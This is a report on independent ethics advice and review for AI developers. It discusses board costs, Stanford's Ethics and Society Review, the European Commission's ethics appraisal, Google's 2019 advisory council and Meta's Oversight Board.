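Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside board in 2018 to advise on AI for policing. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the company trained its employees on implicit bias at the board's suggestion. The board also believed it had changed which products Axon developed and how it designed them. Nine members resigned in 2022 over a plan for Taser-equipped drones, but in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) they wrote that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions.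 People who resign in protest have little reason to flatter the company, though they may want to believe that their years on the board were useful.

None of this shows what the companies would have done without advice, and researchers in the wider field rarely try to find out. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. It is reasonable to believe that advice sometimes changes decisions at a small developer, but how often is unknown.

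### What a board costs

Axon's board published its fees. Each of its 11 members could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings:

11 × ($5,000 + 2 × $5,000) = $165,000 a year

This is the most the company would have paid in fees, because some members declined the money and not everyone attended every meeting. Axon also paid travel expenses and gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, towards staffing the board and preparing its report. Other boards can cost far more. Schuett and colleagues cite a report that members of Meta's Oversight Board earn six-figure salaries for part-time work.

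A start-up could not reasonably spend $165,000 on advice. If ten companies shared such a board, each would pay $16,500, or $18,500 with the Policing Project's $20,000 included. But each would get only a tenth of the board's time. Axon's meetings typically lasted two days, for a total of four days a year, which would give each company about three hours a year.

The fees come to $3,750 for each day a member spends in meetings, which also covers preparation. At that rate, a small developer could instead hire two advisers for a shorter time. The last row of the table assumes a year of support like Digital Catapult's deep dive, with four half-day workshops and then three half-day quarterly meetings.

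| Arrangement | Fees for one company | Meeting time for one company |
|---|---|---|
| Own board of 11 on Axon's terms | $165,000 | 4 days |
| The same board shared by ten companies | $16,500 | About 3 hours |
| Two advisers, one consultation | $3,750 | Half a day |
| Two advisers, a year of support | $26,250 | 3½ days |

The chatbot company would probably do better with two advisers than with a tenth of a large board's time, because three hours is barely enough for 11 people to learn what the product does.

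Advice that costs $16,500 pays for itself if it reduces the company's risk of a $1 million disaster by at least 1.65 percentage points, but nobody seems to have measured such a reduction. The company also has to pay for acting on the advice. If the founders decide to exclude fifteen-year-olds, the lost subscriptions could easily exceed the advisers' fees.

This calculation leaves out most of the harm, because a chatbot that encourages a lonely user's despair harms her and her family far more than it harms the company. Advice can therefore be worth its cost to society even when the developer would lose money by buying it, which gives a public agency or a funder good reason to pay. Morley and colleagues found that practitioners had trouble justifying the extra time and money for ethical design when they could show no clear return. Of the 17 survey respondents who listed extra cost as a disadvantage,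 82% also believed that ethical design improved consumers' trust, which is hard to value in money.

### When sharing saves money

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an outside board could contract with several companies, which would give it more expertise and economies of scale. The savings depend on how much of the work serves every member. If common work costs C, learning about each company costs k, and n companies share the board, each pays:

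C/n + k

Suppose ten companies all make companion chatbots, and their advisers need 20 paid days to work out guidance on teenage users. At Axon's rate the guidance costs $75,000, or $7,500 for each company. The advisers then need two more days to understand each product, which adds $7,500 per company. Each company pays $15,000 in total, compared with $82,500 if it commissioned all the work alone. With a hundred members the price would fall only to $8,250, because someone still has to spend two days on each product. If the companies made unrelated products, such as chatbots, crop sensors and payroll software, they would have little work in common and sharing would save almost nothing.

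The companies that could save most by sharing advisers are therefore the ones that compete with each other. An adviser who knows that one chatbot company will soon add a synthetic voice cannot forget it when a rival asks for advice about voices. Axon's advisers signed agreements to keep products in development confidential until the company made them public, but such an agreement cannot stop an adviser from being influenced by what she knows. A shared board could assign different advisers to direct rivals, but each would then have to learn the subject separately, which would reduce the savings.

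Digital Catapult's *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021) describes a group that largely avoided this problem. Its members came from established organisations, including Arm, the BBC, the Guardian and Rolls-Royce, and met three times in 2020 to share what worked and what didn't "in a safe environment". They strongly agreed that they would achieve more together than alone. It probably helped that organisations such as Rolls-Royce and the Guardian do not compete with each other.

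In *Ethics Nexus*, Albert (2025) proposed a more formal hub, a charity through which AI companies would share safety research. It would have four levels of confidentiality, and a company could keep exclusive use of its findings for six to 18 months before the hub released them more widely. Smaller companies could join in a middle tier. The hub would suit a small developer badly, because members earn access by contributing research and a five-person company has little to offer. The delay is also an ethical problem, because if one chatbot company discovered how to stop its bot from encouraging self-harm, its rivals' users would remain at risk for at least six months.

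Shared advisers also know each company less well. Schuett and colleagues expect any external board to take longer than an internal one to get information and understand a company's culture. Axon's board served only one company, yet product presentations took up much of its early meetings. Axon later sent briefings and short videos in advance so members could use the meetings for discussion. Advisers shared by ten companies would have to study ten sets of these materials.

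Developers may also have to wait for advice. Digital Catapult (2020) appointed six more advisers to keep up with demand. The wait can be longer when a board meets only twice a year, because a company whose question comes up just after a meeting waits nearly six months for the next one. Axon's board dealt with this by forming a subcommittee on face recognition that could confer by phone.

### Objections to outside advice

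Critics can argue that advisers weaken a company's own thinking. Schuett and colleagues, who warned of this in risk assessment, suggest that a company can reduce the danger by making clear what its ethics board will and won't do and by giving its own teams reasons to stay careful. Axon's board also saw the problem and repeatedly urged the company to develop checklists and other tools that engineers and product managers could use without the board. In a very small company, the danger is probably greatest when it grows, because founders who have always sent hard questions to an adviser may hire 30 people without teaching any of them to ask those questions.

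Another objection is that advice comes too late to alter the product. Deng and colleagues found that companies typically consult users too late, after settling a product's main features. Axon's board learned of one product shortly before meeting to discuss it. The board concluded that it should be involved before design begins, while changes are still easy to make.

Start-ups have less to undo, but only briefly. Once the chatbot company's investors have seen a month of figures on how long users talk, it will be hard to persuade the founders to shorten conversations. An adviser they can call this week is therefore more useful to them than an eminent board that meets in the spring.

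The objection that advice goes to the companies that need it least is harder to answer. A founder who volunteers for an ethics consultation is probably more careful than one who never considers it. In the survey by Morley and colleagues, respondents were reasonably confident that they could design products ethically, but the researchers suspected that this confidence reflected a narrow understanding of ethics. People who think ethics means data protection, and who have already dealt with that, will not see why they should pay for advice.

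Conscientious founders also make mistakes, and they are the most likely to act on advice. Digital Catapult reached less interested founders by making consultations part of its accelerator, but even those founders had chosen to apply. Optional advice will mostly miss reckless developers. To reach them, someone has to make advice a condition of something they want, such as funding.

### What the developer must supply itself

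A developer needs at least one named person who receives the advice, decides what to do about it and has the power to carry out the decision. In a company of five this has to be a founder, because nobody else can delay a launch. Interviewees told Morley and colleagues that employees who feel responsible but lack senior support risk burnout and retaliation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* reports that even steps that needed few resources and that one person could take alone were more common where leaders were committed and the organisation had policies and principles on responsible AI. The study does not show that the commitment came first, but the association is a reason to doubt that an adviser can do much for a company whose leaders are indifferent.

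The named person does not have to do all the work. Start-ups told Digital Catapult that the person who checks whether data is biased might not be the one who checks whether hiring is fair. At the chatbot company, one founder could be responsible for what the bot does when a user mentions suicide, and another for the age limit. Both should set a date by which they will accept or reject each recommendation, and give written reasons for each decision.

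Axon designated an employee outside the normal chain of command as liaison to its board. Staff could also bring ethical concerns to him and one board member, who both served as ombudspeople. An outside contact like this might be even more useful in a tiny company, where an employee who objects to a feature may have nobody to tell except the founder who came up with it.

Advice also has to become part of the routine work of building software. Morley and colleagues recommend that companies make ethics review as standard as code review, in which one programmer checks another's work, and add prompts to their project management software. At the chatbot company, anyone changing how the bot says goodbye could see a prompt to consider whether the change makes it harder for users to leave. An adviser can help write the prompt, but someone at the company has to respond to it every time.

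The company also has to provide the facts, including facts about systems it does not control. Members of Digital Catapult's industry group were wary of taking responsibility for AI they did not fully understand, and discussed a chain of assurances in which each supplier would tell the next company what it had checked. The chatbot company would have to ask its model supplier how the model was tested with distressed users, because an adviser has no contract with that supplier and no standing to ask.

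## Ethics review as a condition of funding

Nearly every developer depends on outside resources, such as grants for a university laboratory or capital and computing power for a start-up. Whoever supplies these can require an ethics review first, even from a developer with no interest in ethics.

Tying ethics review to funding also avoids late advice, because researchers usually get the money before they start the work. Bernstein and colleagues contrast this with AI conferences such as NeurIPS, which have asked authors to discuss ethics in the papers they submit. By then the researchers have collected their data and built their model.

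### How Stanford's review works

Stanford University began the best documented scheme of this kind in 2020. Researchers seeking grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) of their project before HAI releases any money.

Applicants submit a statement of about one page with their proposal. Stanford University's instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, ask them to describe each risk, name a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how their design applies that principle. A team building software that senses stress might write that employers could use it to watch their staff, that people should control any system that senses them, and that all data will therefore stay on the user's device. Stanford began asking for principles and design decisions because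 early applicants had named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The statement should not cover risks to study volunteers, because the university's institutional review board handles those.

HAI then judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund, so the ethics panel doesn't have to read the rest. The panel consists of professors from fields such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. Two of them read each proposal, one from roughly the applicants' field and one from another. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the scores, which the researchers never see, to pick out difficult proposals for the whole panel to discuss.

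All applicants receive the written comments. Some learn at the same time that the panel will recommend their project. Others have to reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting. This stage takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, and the researchers' replies become part of their statement. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. HAI kept the final decision, so the panel can delay a grant or advise against it but cannot refuse it.

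One large proposal was for AI tutors that would teach in real schools. The panel asked whose data the system would learn from, whether schools would use it to replace teachers, and whether it would neglect pupils likely to drop out. The researchers promised to test the system with diverse groups of pupils and to design it on the assumption that a teacher is in the room. On pupils likely to drop out, they said only that they aimed to find an answer through the research and would consult experts in educational equity. The panel accepted all three replies, although the last committed the team to much less than the promise about teachers.

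### The first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which are smaller and fund early work. The panel asked for a further round from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29%). Three of the seed projects went through several rounds, and the panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals by theme. The right-hand column of this table counts only risks that the researchers had not mentioned themselves.

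| Risk | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the institutional review board, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse, for example by an authoritarian government | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
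| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel added at least one risk for 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 that it cleared without asking for a reply. It offered remedies much less often, suggesting specific ways to reduce a risk in six cases and a possible collaborator in two. Some researchers wanted more guidance. One medical researcher said that the hard part was judging how much a particular concern mattered, and that the review had not helped with this.

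Twenty-six researchers from 23 of the 35 seed-grant projects answered a survey, and 16 people from 15 projects gave interviews. All survey respondents were willing to submit future proposals to the review, although 37% of those who had not needed a further round would do so only if required. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. The journal version of the study, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), gives 95% confidence intervals of 87% to 100% for willingness and 37% to 77% for influence.

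The 58% represents 15 people, five of whom only "somewhat" agreed. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) also gave 67% for researchers who had gone through a further round, but that is four people out of six.

The interviews show more clearly what "influence" meant. Four people named something they had changed, and one of them had rebuilt the whole research question around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape their project later. One said the panel's points might have made a difference, but they concerned data collection, which the team had already finished. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer whose team was designing buildings that sense their occupants' well-being, told HAI that the panel had warned that a future employer could misuse the sensors, a danger the team had not thoroughly considered. The team expanded its research to ask how people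 do and don't want their data used.

Self-reports like these cannot show what the researchers would have done without the review. Nobody had measured their attitudes or plans beforehand, and a few had applied to HAI partly because it had an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. If one researcher from each of the 12 projects that did not reply had said the review changed nothing, the share reporting an influence would have fallen from 58% to 39%. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which had to revise their plans. Researchers who may want another grant from HAI also have some reason to avoid criticising its procedures, even though the interviewers came from outside the ESR and HAI faculty and promised not to use names.

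The answers also do not show that a changed design did less harm. Stanford could find out more by checking whether researchers kept their promises. For example, the team with the stress sensor promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper from the project, and anyone could read the papers to see if it did. Stanford does not seem to have published such a check.

### What Stanford changed

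In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) described five years of running the ESR, which had by then worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. These categories differ from those of the first year, so the figures do not show that the research had become riskier.

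The clearest change was in the guidance. Researchers in the first year had disliked starting from a blank page, and several had asked for examples or training. The instructions now list common risks, each with a sample principle and a sample commitment. One team, which was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, realised from the examples that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The researchers proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the ESR of its own accord. The ESR then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

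Stanford also tried to make its panel less critical. In the first year, the professors on it tended to point out faults, as they were used to doing when reviewing papers, when they were supposed to be helping. The later instructions tell applicants that the ESR is meant to be a coach.

The review is hard to scale up because each proposal needs two readers, so 41 proposals require 82 readings and 400 would require 800. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the review's founders, called this the biggest challenge. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff or junior researchers could halve the professors' workload by first filtering out projects without substantial risks. By 2021–22, two staff members had joined the panel.

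The NSF may face the same problem on a much larger scale. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that a US law, the CHIPS and Science Act, directs the NSF to include ethical and social considerations when it judges proposals. Stanford HAI advised the NSF that adding one or two reviewers to its existing panels might take less time than creating a separate process. But this would also mix ethics with scientific merit. An engineer interviewed in the first year had worried that the two would be combined in a single weighted score, so that a project's social good would count towards its chance of a grant.

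Stanford HAI still requires the review. Its 2025 call for proposals, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and listed the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria. There seems to have been no second survey of whether the review changes projects.

### The European Commission's appraisal

The European Commission applies the same principle to far more projects. Applicants fill in a checklist of ethics issues. After a proposal succeeds on scientific merit, two or more outside experts usually screen it, and they can refer serious cases for a fuller assessment. They may clear a project, clear it with conditions or, very rarely, reject it.

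*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers three funding schemes between 2016 and 2019 under Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe. The schemes funded every field of research, not just AI. Of 8,482 proposals in line for funding, 58% received conditional clearance. In those proposals, applicants had identified 8,002 ethics issues and the experts found 18,283. In the physical sciences and engineering, the group that includes information science, the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants.

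The applicants had not necessarily overlooked 10,000 dangers. The gap was widest for research in countries outside the EU and for environment, health and safety. These subjects require many legal documents, and scientists may not think of a missing permit as an ethical matter. The study also treated the experts' judgement as correct and could not test it.

The experts required 5.3% of the conditionally cleared projects to appoint an independent ethics adviser, and 0.9% to set up an advisory board. They did this when the issues were complex or serious, or when the applicants had not shown that they could manage them. Among grants from the European Research Council (ERC), 14.9% needed an adviser, compared with 1.2% for the other two schemes, which fund fellowships and doctoral training. Buljan and colleagues could not explain the difference.

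An appointed adviser can follow the project as it develops, which Stanford's panel does not do. But the Commission often gives up its strongest leverage early by signing the grant agreement before the ethics requirements are due. In the fellowship and training schemes, more than 99% of the requirements fell due after signing, compared with 26% for ERC grants. A Stanford researcher gets no money until the panel has finished, while a European fellow could typically satisfy a requirement three months into the grant.

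### A committee modelled on biosafety

Both systems ask every applicant for an ethics statement or checklist. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposed a more graduated system, modelled on the American committees that oversee work with modified DNA. Those committees sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups, and the most dangerous experiments also need review by national officials. Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration then at Virginia Tech, suggested four similar groups for AI, with local committees and a federal one above them.

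| Example | Risk group | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom demonstration on a system with no network connection | None given | None |
| Taking apart an existing system in a laboratory to see how it works | 1 | The researchers notify the local committee |
| Early test of a learning algorithm, without contact with people | 2 | The local committee must approve |
| Pilot study with healthy volunteers | 2 or 3 | Local committees must approve, and the federal committee advises |
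| Robot that bonds with a family, used outside the laboratory | 3 | The local committee reviews, and the federal committee advises on containment |
| Release of a system without a reliable off switch | 3 or 4 | The local and federal committees both review |

Each local committee would have at least seven members with expertise in AI, including one from outside the institution. It would consider only the risks of harm from a particular project, not the value of AI research in general.

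This design saves effort on low-risk projects. The companion chatbot would get serious scrutiny, because Jordan's example for group 3 is an AI that forms emotional bonds, as in the film *AI*. Researchers developing such a system would have to develop remedies for misuse or loss of control at the same time. The example was science fiction in 2019, but in 2026 five people with a rented language model can sell something fairly close to it.

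The analogy with biology is weaker for general-purpose models. A dangerous virus is dangerous in any laboratory, but the same language model can correct spelling, which Jordan puts in group 2, or simulate a girlfriend. A committee would have to classify each use and reassess it whenever the use changed. Jordan also acknowledged known faults of review boards, including rigid procedures, capture by powerful interests and researchers who deliberately evade the rules. Besides a willing funder, the design would need Congress to authorise the federal committee.

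### A company with private money

If the chatbot company has raised all its money from private investors, a public funder has no leverage over it. Bernstein and colleagues argue that, because researchers can always seek money elsewhere, the ESR does not threaten academic freedom. This is a fair defence of a university scheme, but the same freedom lets a founder who dislikes the panel's questions avoid them by going to an investor who does not ask any.

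Other suppliers could impose the condition. The strongest candidate is the firm that rents the company its language model, because the company has no product without it. A cloud provider could do the same with computing power. Digital Catapult's accelerator came close, but it only required companies to attend and gave no verdict. A commercial supplier would have less reason to insist, since it earns money from every conversation the chatbot has and could lose the customer to a less demanding rival. It might also have thousands of customers to review. Suppliers would probably need to adopt the condition together, or a government would have to require it.

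A large company has no outside funder to satisfy, but its managers control resources that its teams want. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require an ethics review before giving a team new staff positions. This would reach teams that would never volunteer for review, but the company, as both funder and developer, could waive the requirement whenever a launch was urgent. Outside reviewers would advise the company on ethics but have no control over the funding.

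### A project that changes after the grant

An ethics review before funding assesses a project's plan, which may later change. For example, a team might receive a grant to build a chatbot that helps students practise Spanish, then discover that the students mostly talk to it about loneliness. The team's original ethics statement would not cover that use.

The founders of the ESR planned to ask for a short ethics update in each project's annual report. HAI's 2025 call requires a final report after one year on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not list the ethics commitments among the topics. HAI will also have paid out the money by then. The European Commission's experts asked for a later ethics check in about 7% of the conditionally cleared proposals that Buljan and colleagues studied.

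Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that approval beforehand can never be enough and that reviewers should also look back at what happened. For an AI project, a funder could combine the two by paying in instalments. It might release $50,000 of a $75,000 grant at the start, and the rest once the team has reported any change in the purpose or users of its system. The Spanish tutor's developers would then have to discuss loneliness with someone before they received the last $25,000. Paying in instalments would not help after the grant ends, when many research projects turn into products.

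### A panel of the applicants' colleagues

Stanford's panellists don't work on the projects they review, but they belong to the same university as the applicants and may sit on committees with them or hope to work with them. In the first year, someone who co-wrote the evaluation was also a dean, with authority over some of the applicants and panellists. To protect its reviewers, the ESR keeps the first comments anonymous and has the chairs handle everything after that. On a small panel, though, an applicant may well guess who wrote a critical comment.

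The panel approved all 41 projects, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. This doesn't prove that colleagues go easy on each other, since the European Commission's outside experts also almost never reject a project. Reviewers in both systems prefer to repair a proposal rather than reject it, so a perfect approval record could result from either good repairs or lenient reviewing.

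Colleagues can also be easier to talk to. A team studying sea levels told the panel that the panel's question about sharing results with nearby indigenous communities misunderstood how sea levels work. The panel accepted this and moved on, and the researcher was grateful not to have to invent an answer for a form. Universities could keep some of this ease and reduce the conflict by exchanging reviewers, so that at least one of the two reviewers came from another university.

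### Reflection or form-filling

Margaret Levi, another of the ESR's founders, said in 2021 that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher". The condition forces people to take part, in the hope that having to write something down will make them start to think. In some cases this clearly happened. One engineer said the team spent two hours coming up with bad uses for its own technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

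Some people treated the review as a formality. An engineer who had replied to the panel twice felt that the last round was busywork because the questions would not change the design. Dawson and colleagues say that approval for research on human subjects has become a "tick box" exercise for some scientists, and the committees that grant it have had decades to improve. In Europe, the number of ethical issues that applicants identified themselves did not rise between 2016 and 2019. This is only weak evidence that applicants do not learn from mandatory review, because different people apply each year.

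Guidance makes the problem harder, because the examples that helped the chemists to spot a danger also show an uninterested applicant what an acceptable answer looks like. HAI's 2025 call allows applicants to use AI in writing their proposals, and a chatbot can write a page of plausible risks and remedies in seconds. A well-written statement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has thought about the project.

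A conversation is harder to fake than a written reply. Bernstein and colleagues considered replacing the reply with a short meeting for every project that the panel does not clear at once. The chatbot company's founders could easily generate a paragraph on emotional dependence, but would find it harder to explain to two informed people why the bot asks users who say goodnight to stay. Meetings would take more of the reviewers' time, so a funder with hundreds of applicants would have to reserve them for the riskiest projects.

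## Independence: who appoints, houses and pays the adviser

Stanford's panellists share an employer with the people they review. An adviser to a company usually has a closer tie, because the company picks her, signs her contract and pays her fee. Since the label "independent" gives outsiders very little information, it is more useful to ask who could take away her post, pay or access, and how quickly.

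### Seven things to check

In the journal version of their paper, Schuett and colleagues go through the choices a company faces when it creates an ethics board. Several affect the board's independence, and an outsider can check many of these in a charter or contract.

| Part of independence | Question | Answer that favours independence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Is the board legally separate from the company? | Yes, and the company cannot dissolve it at will |
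| First appointments | Who chose the first members? | A committee with the time and expertise to choose well |
| Later appointments | Who fills vacancies? | The board itself |
| Removal | Who can dismiss a member, and for what? | A large majority, and only for misconduct |
| Length of term | How soon does a member need someone's approval to stay? | After several years |
| Money | Who pays, and can they stop? | The company pays a trust years in advance |
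| Other ties | What else could a member gain or lose? | No shares, research grants or hope of a job |

The first appointments probably matter most, because the first members set the board's habits and, if the board fills its own vacancies, choose their successors. A board that chooses its own members is better protected from company influence, but harder for anyone else to correct if it becomes a group of like-minded friends.

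If the company fills the vacancies, the length of a term determines how fast it can remake the board. Suppose members serve staggered terms of T years, with an equal share of seats falling vacant each year. The company will have chosen a majority of the members after about

T/2 years

On a board of 21 with three-year terms, seven seats fall vacant every year, so the company would have chosen a majority of 11 members in just over a year and a half. With one-year terms, this would take about six months.

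Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. Nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. These rules would also protect a member whom the company should never have appointed, which is another reason to appoint carefully.

Funding can influence advisers even if nobody threatens to cut it, because they know when their budget runs out. Schuett and colleagues see only two plausible sources of funding, the company and philanthropists, and they prefer that the company pay indirectly. The amount also matters, since a professor who earned up to $15,000 a year from Axon, on top of a salary, could resign without hardship. A full-time adviser would understand the company better but would depend on it for her living.

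Other ties weaken a board's independence more when the board is small. The boards that Schuett and colleagues compared had between 5 and 22 members. One member with shares in the company would make up a fifth of the smallest board but less than a twentieth of the largest.

### Three contracts, and the cost of distance

An external board is a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit, that usually has a contract with the company. Schuett and colleagues describe three ways to include individual advisers in this arrangement. The entries in the table's last column depend on who holds each adviser's contract.

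| Position of the advisers | Who engages them | What the company can do about one awkward adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of the separate entity | The entity, under its own rules | End its contract with the whole entity |
| Contractors of the separate entity | The entity | The same, or press the entity's managers to drop her |
| Contractors of the company | The company | Let her contract lapse |

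If the company contracts with each adviser directly, the separate entity gives her little protection. In the other two arrangements, the company can't easily remove one adviser without a quarrel with the whole board, which other people would probably notice.

An external board can also bind the company by contract, which is much harder for a committee of employees. Employees are also easier to silence. In 2022 Twitter dismissed several members of its ethical AI team, effectively shutting it down. But Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would limit their freedom.

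The more distant an adviser is from the company, the less the adviser tends to know about it. Employees know which team is behind schedule, whom to ask for a test result, and which worries engineers mention at lunch but leave out of their reports. Outsiders have public information and whatever the company decides to send them. The company can withhold a document, send it late or bury the important page in a long file, and some of this will happen without bad intent.

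A board can get information by formally demanding documents or by getting to know a few trusted employees. Managers' reports may be too favourable and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine several sources and cross-check important information. They expect the most objective information to come from the company's internal auditors and from outside assurance firms. Part-time outsiders have little time to gather and check all this information.

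A company can reduce the problem by letting a board member sit in on its teams' meetings. She would learn a great deal about the product, but the people on those teams would effectively become her colleagues, and after six months she might find it awkward to recommend that the company cancel their project.

### Google's council of 2019

In late March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of its AI. Google had chosen all of them. One was Luciano Floridi, who was also chairing Digital Catapult's ethics committee.

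Two appointments were immediately controversial. Many Google employees objected to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because she opposed legal protections for transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her selection revived an argument from the year before, when employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the US Department of Defense.

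Employees petitioned against the appointments. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher on the council, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google closed the council about a week after its launch, before it had met.

People can reasonably disagree about whether James belonged on the council. If its members had all shared the politics of Google's staff, it would have represented only some of Google's users. But face-recognition systems may misclassify transgender people, who had reason to doubt that James would take such harm seriously.

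Google was badly placed to settle the argument because it had picked every member itself, so critics could treat each choice as a statement of the company's values. A formation committee might have foreseen the objections, or at least explained its reasons. Secure terms would not have ended the dispute, since both women would have kept their seats. But secure terms and a separate legal form would have made it much harder for Google to shut down the whole council within days because its membership had become embarrassing.

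### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta built a far more durable body in the same period. The company, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, which is a different job from advising on how to build AI, although Meta plans to use AI for more of its moderation. The Board is relevant here because no other technology company has gone so far to make a group of outside advisers independent.

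Meta pays into a trust, which funds a limited liability company that contracts with the members of the Oversight Board. The members therefore have no contract with Meta itself. The separation is incomplete, because Meta appointed the trustees, who manage the company and formally appoint the Board's members.

Meta also chose many of the first members, as one of them acknowledged in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* in March 2026. The Board now recruits its own members. Anyone may suggest a candidate, and a committee of members reviews the candidates and proposes which ones to appoint. Members serve three-year terms and can stay for two more. Under the Board's charter, the trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

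The Board's decisions on individual posts are final. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the charter gave it authority to overrule even the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In one recent case, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned the public about scams, and Meta complied.

The Board can only recommend policy changes, though Meta has committed to responding publicly. This limits the Board where it could have the most effect, because changing the rule behind a video's removal could affect millions of videos rather than just the one the Board orders restored.

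In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, report that it had made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but "in part" could mean nearly all of a recommendation or only a minor clause. By Meta's own count, given by Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 recommendations, though a response may be a refusal.

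### The Board's money and standing in 2026

In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year to the Board for three years, about 180 times the most that Axon could have paid its board in annual fees. In May 2026 Meta promised enough extra money to keep the Board running through 2028. The Board did not disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

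The new money goes into an irrevocable trust, as the Board's co-chair explained (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Meta cannot take back what it has paid, so it cannot punish the Board this year for a decision it dislikes. But it has no evident duty to pay again after 2028. A member who joins in December 2026 for a three-year term will still be serving when the secured funding ends, and will know that Meta's managers are deciding whether to renew it.

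Meta has long encouraged its Oversight Board to look for other funding. According to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, an account of the budget negotiations, no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. Carozza said talks with AI companies had been "really preliminary".

The Board has begun addressing AI companies too. In July 2026 it said that leading AI models might be restricting free expression, which Bell (2026) described as an attempt to extend its influence beyond Meta. In October it published an *Open Letter* (2026) to AI developers, titled with the claim that AI needs independent oversight with the right design. A second paying company would make the Board less dependent on Meta. That prospect also gives the Board an interest in persuading AI companies that they need something like it, and readers should allow for this when its members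 recommend their own model of oversight.

The Board has publicly criticised Meta despite depending on it. On 20 October 2026, less than five months after new funding was announced, its co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reported that Meta blamed technical faults for the removals, while critics complained of suppression.

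The co-chairs' criticism of their only funder on a politically sensitive subject is stronger evidence of independence than a promise in a charter. It is still limited evidence, because outsiders cannot know which criticisms the Board's members thought of and decided not to make.

### What Board members want from frontier developers

Several Board members argued in 2026 that frontier developers should accept similar oversight. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience of the Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. For oversight to be independent, a developer similarly has to accept restraints before temptation arises, and someone else has to enforce them.

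Nossel had earlier criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its model, Claude. She called it "simultaneously heartening, earnest and deeply alarming" in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. Her objection, as Yoshino and Lemos summarise it, is that the constitution has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. A company that writes its own standards, interprets them and judges whether it has met them is not bound by anyone else.

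Yoshino and Lemos set out minimum requirements for an oversight body at a frontier developer. The company should not be able to withdraw the body's funding. Its members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. The body should publish its decisions with reasons, and the company should have to respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its advice.

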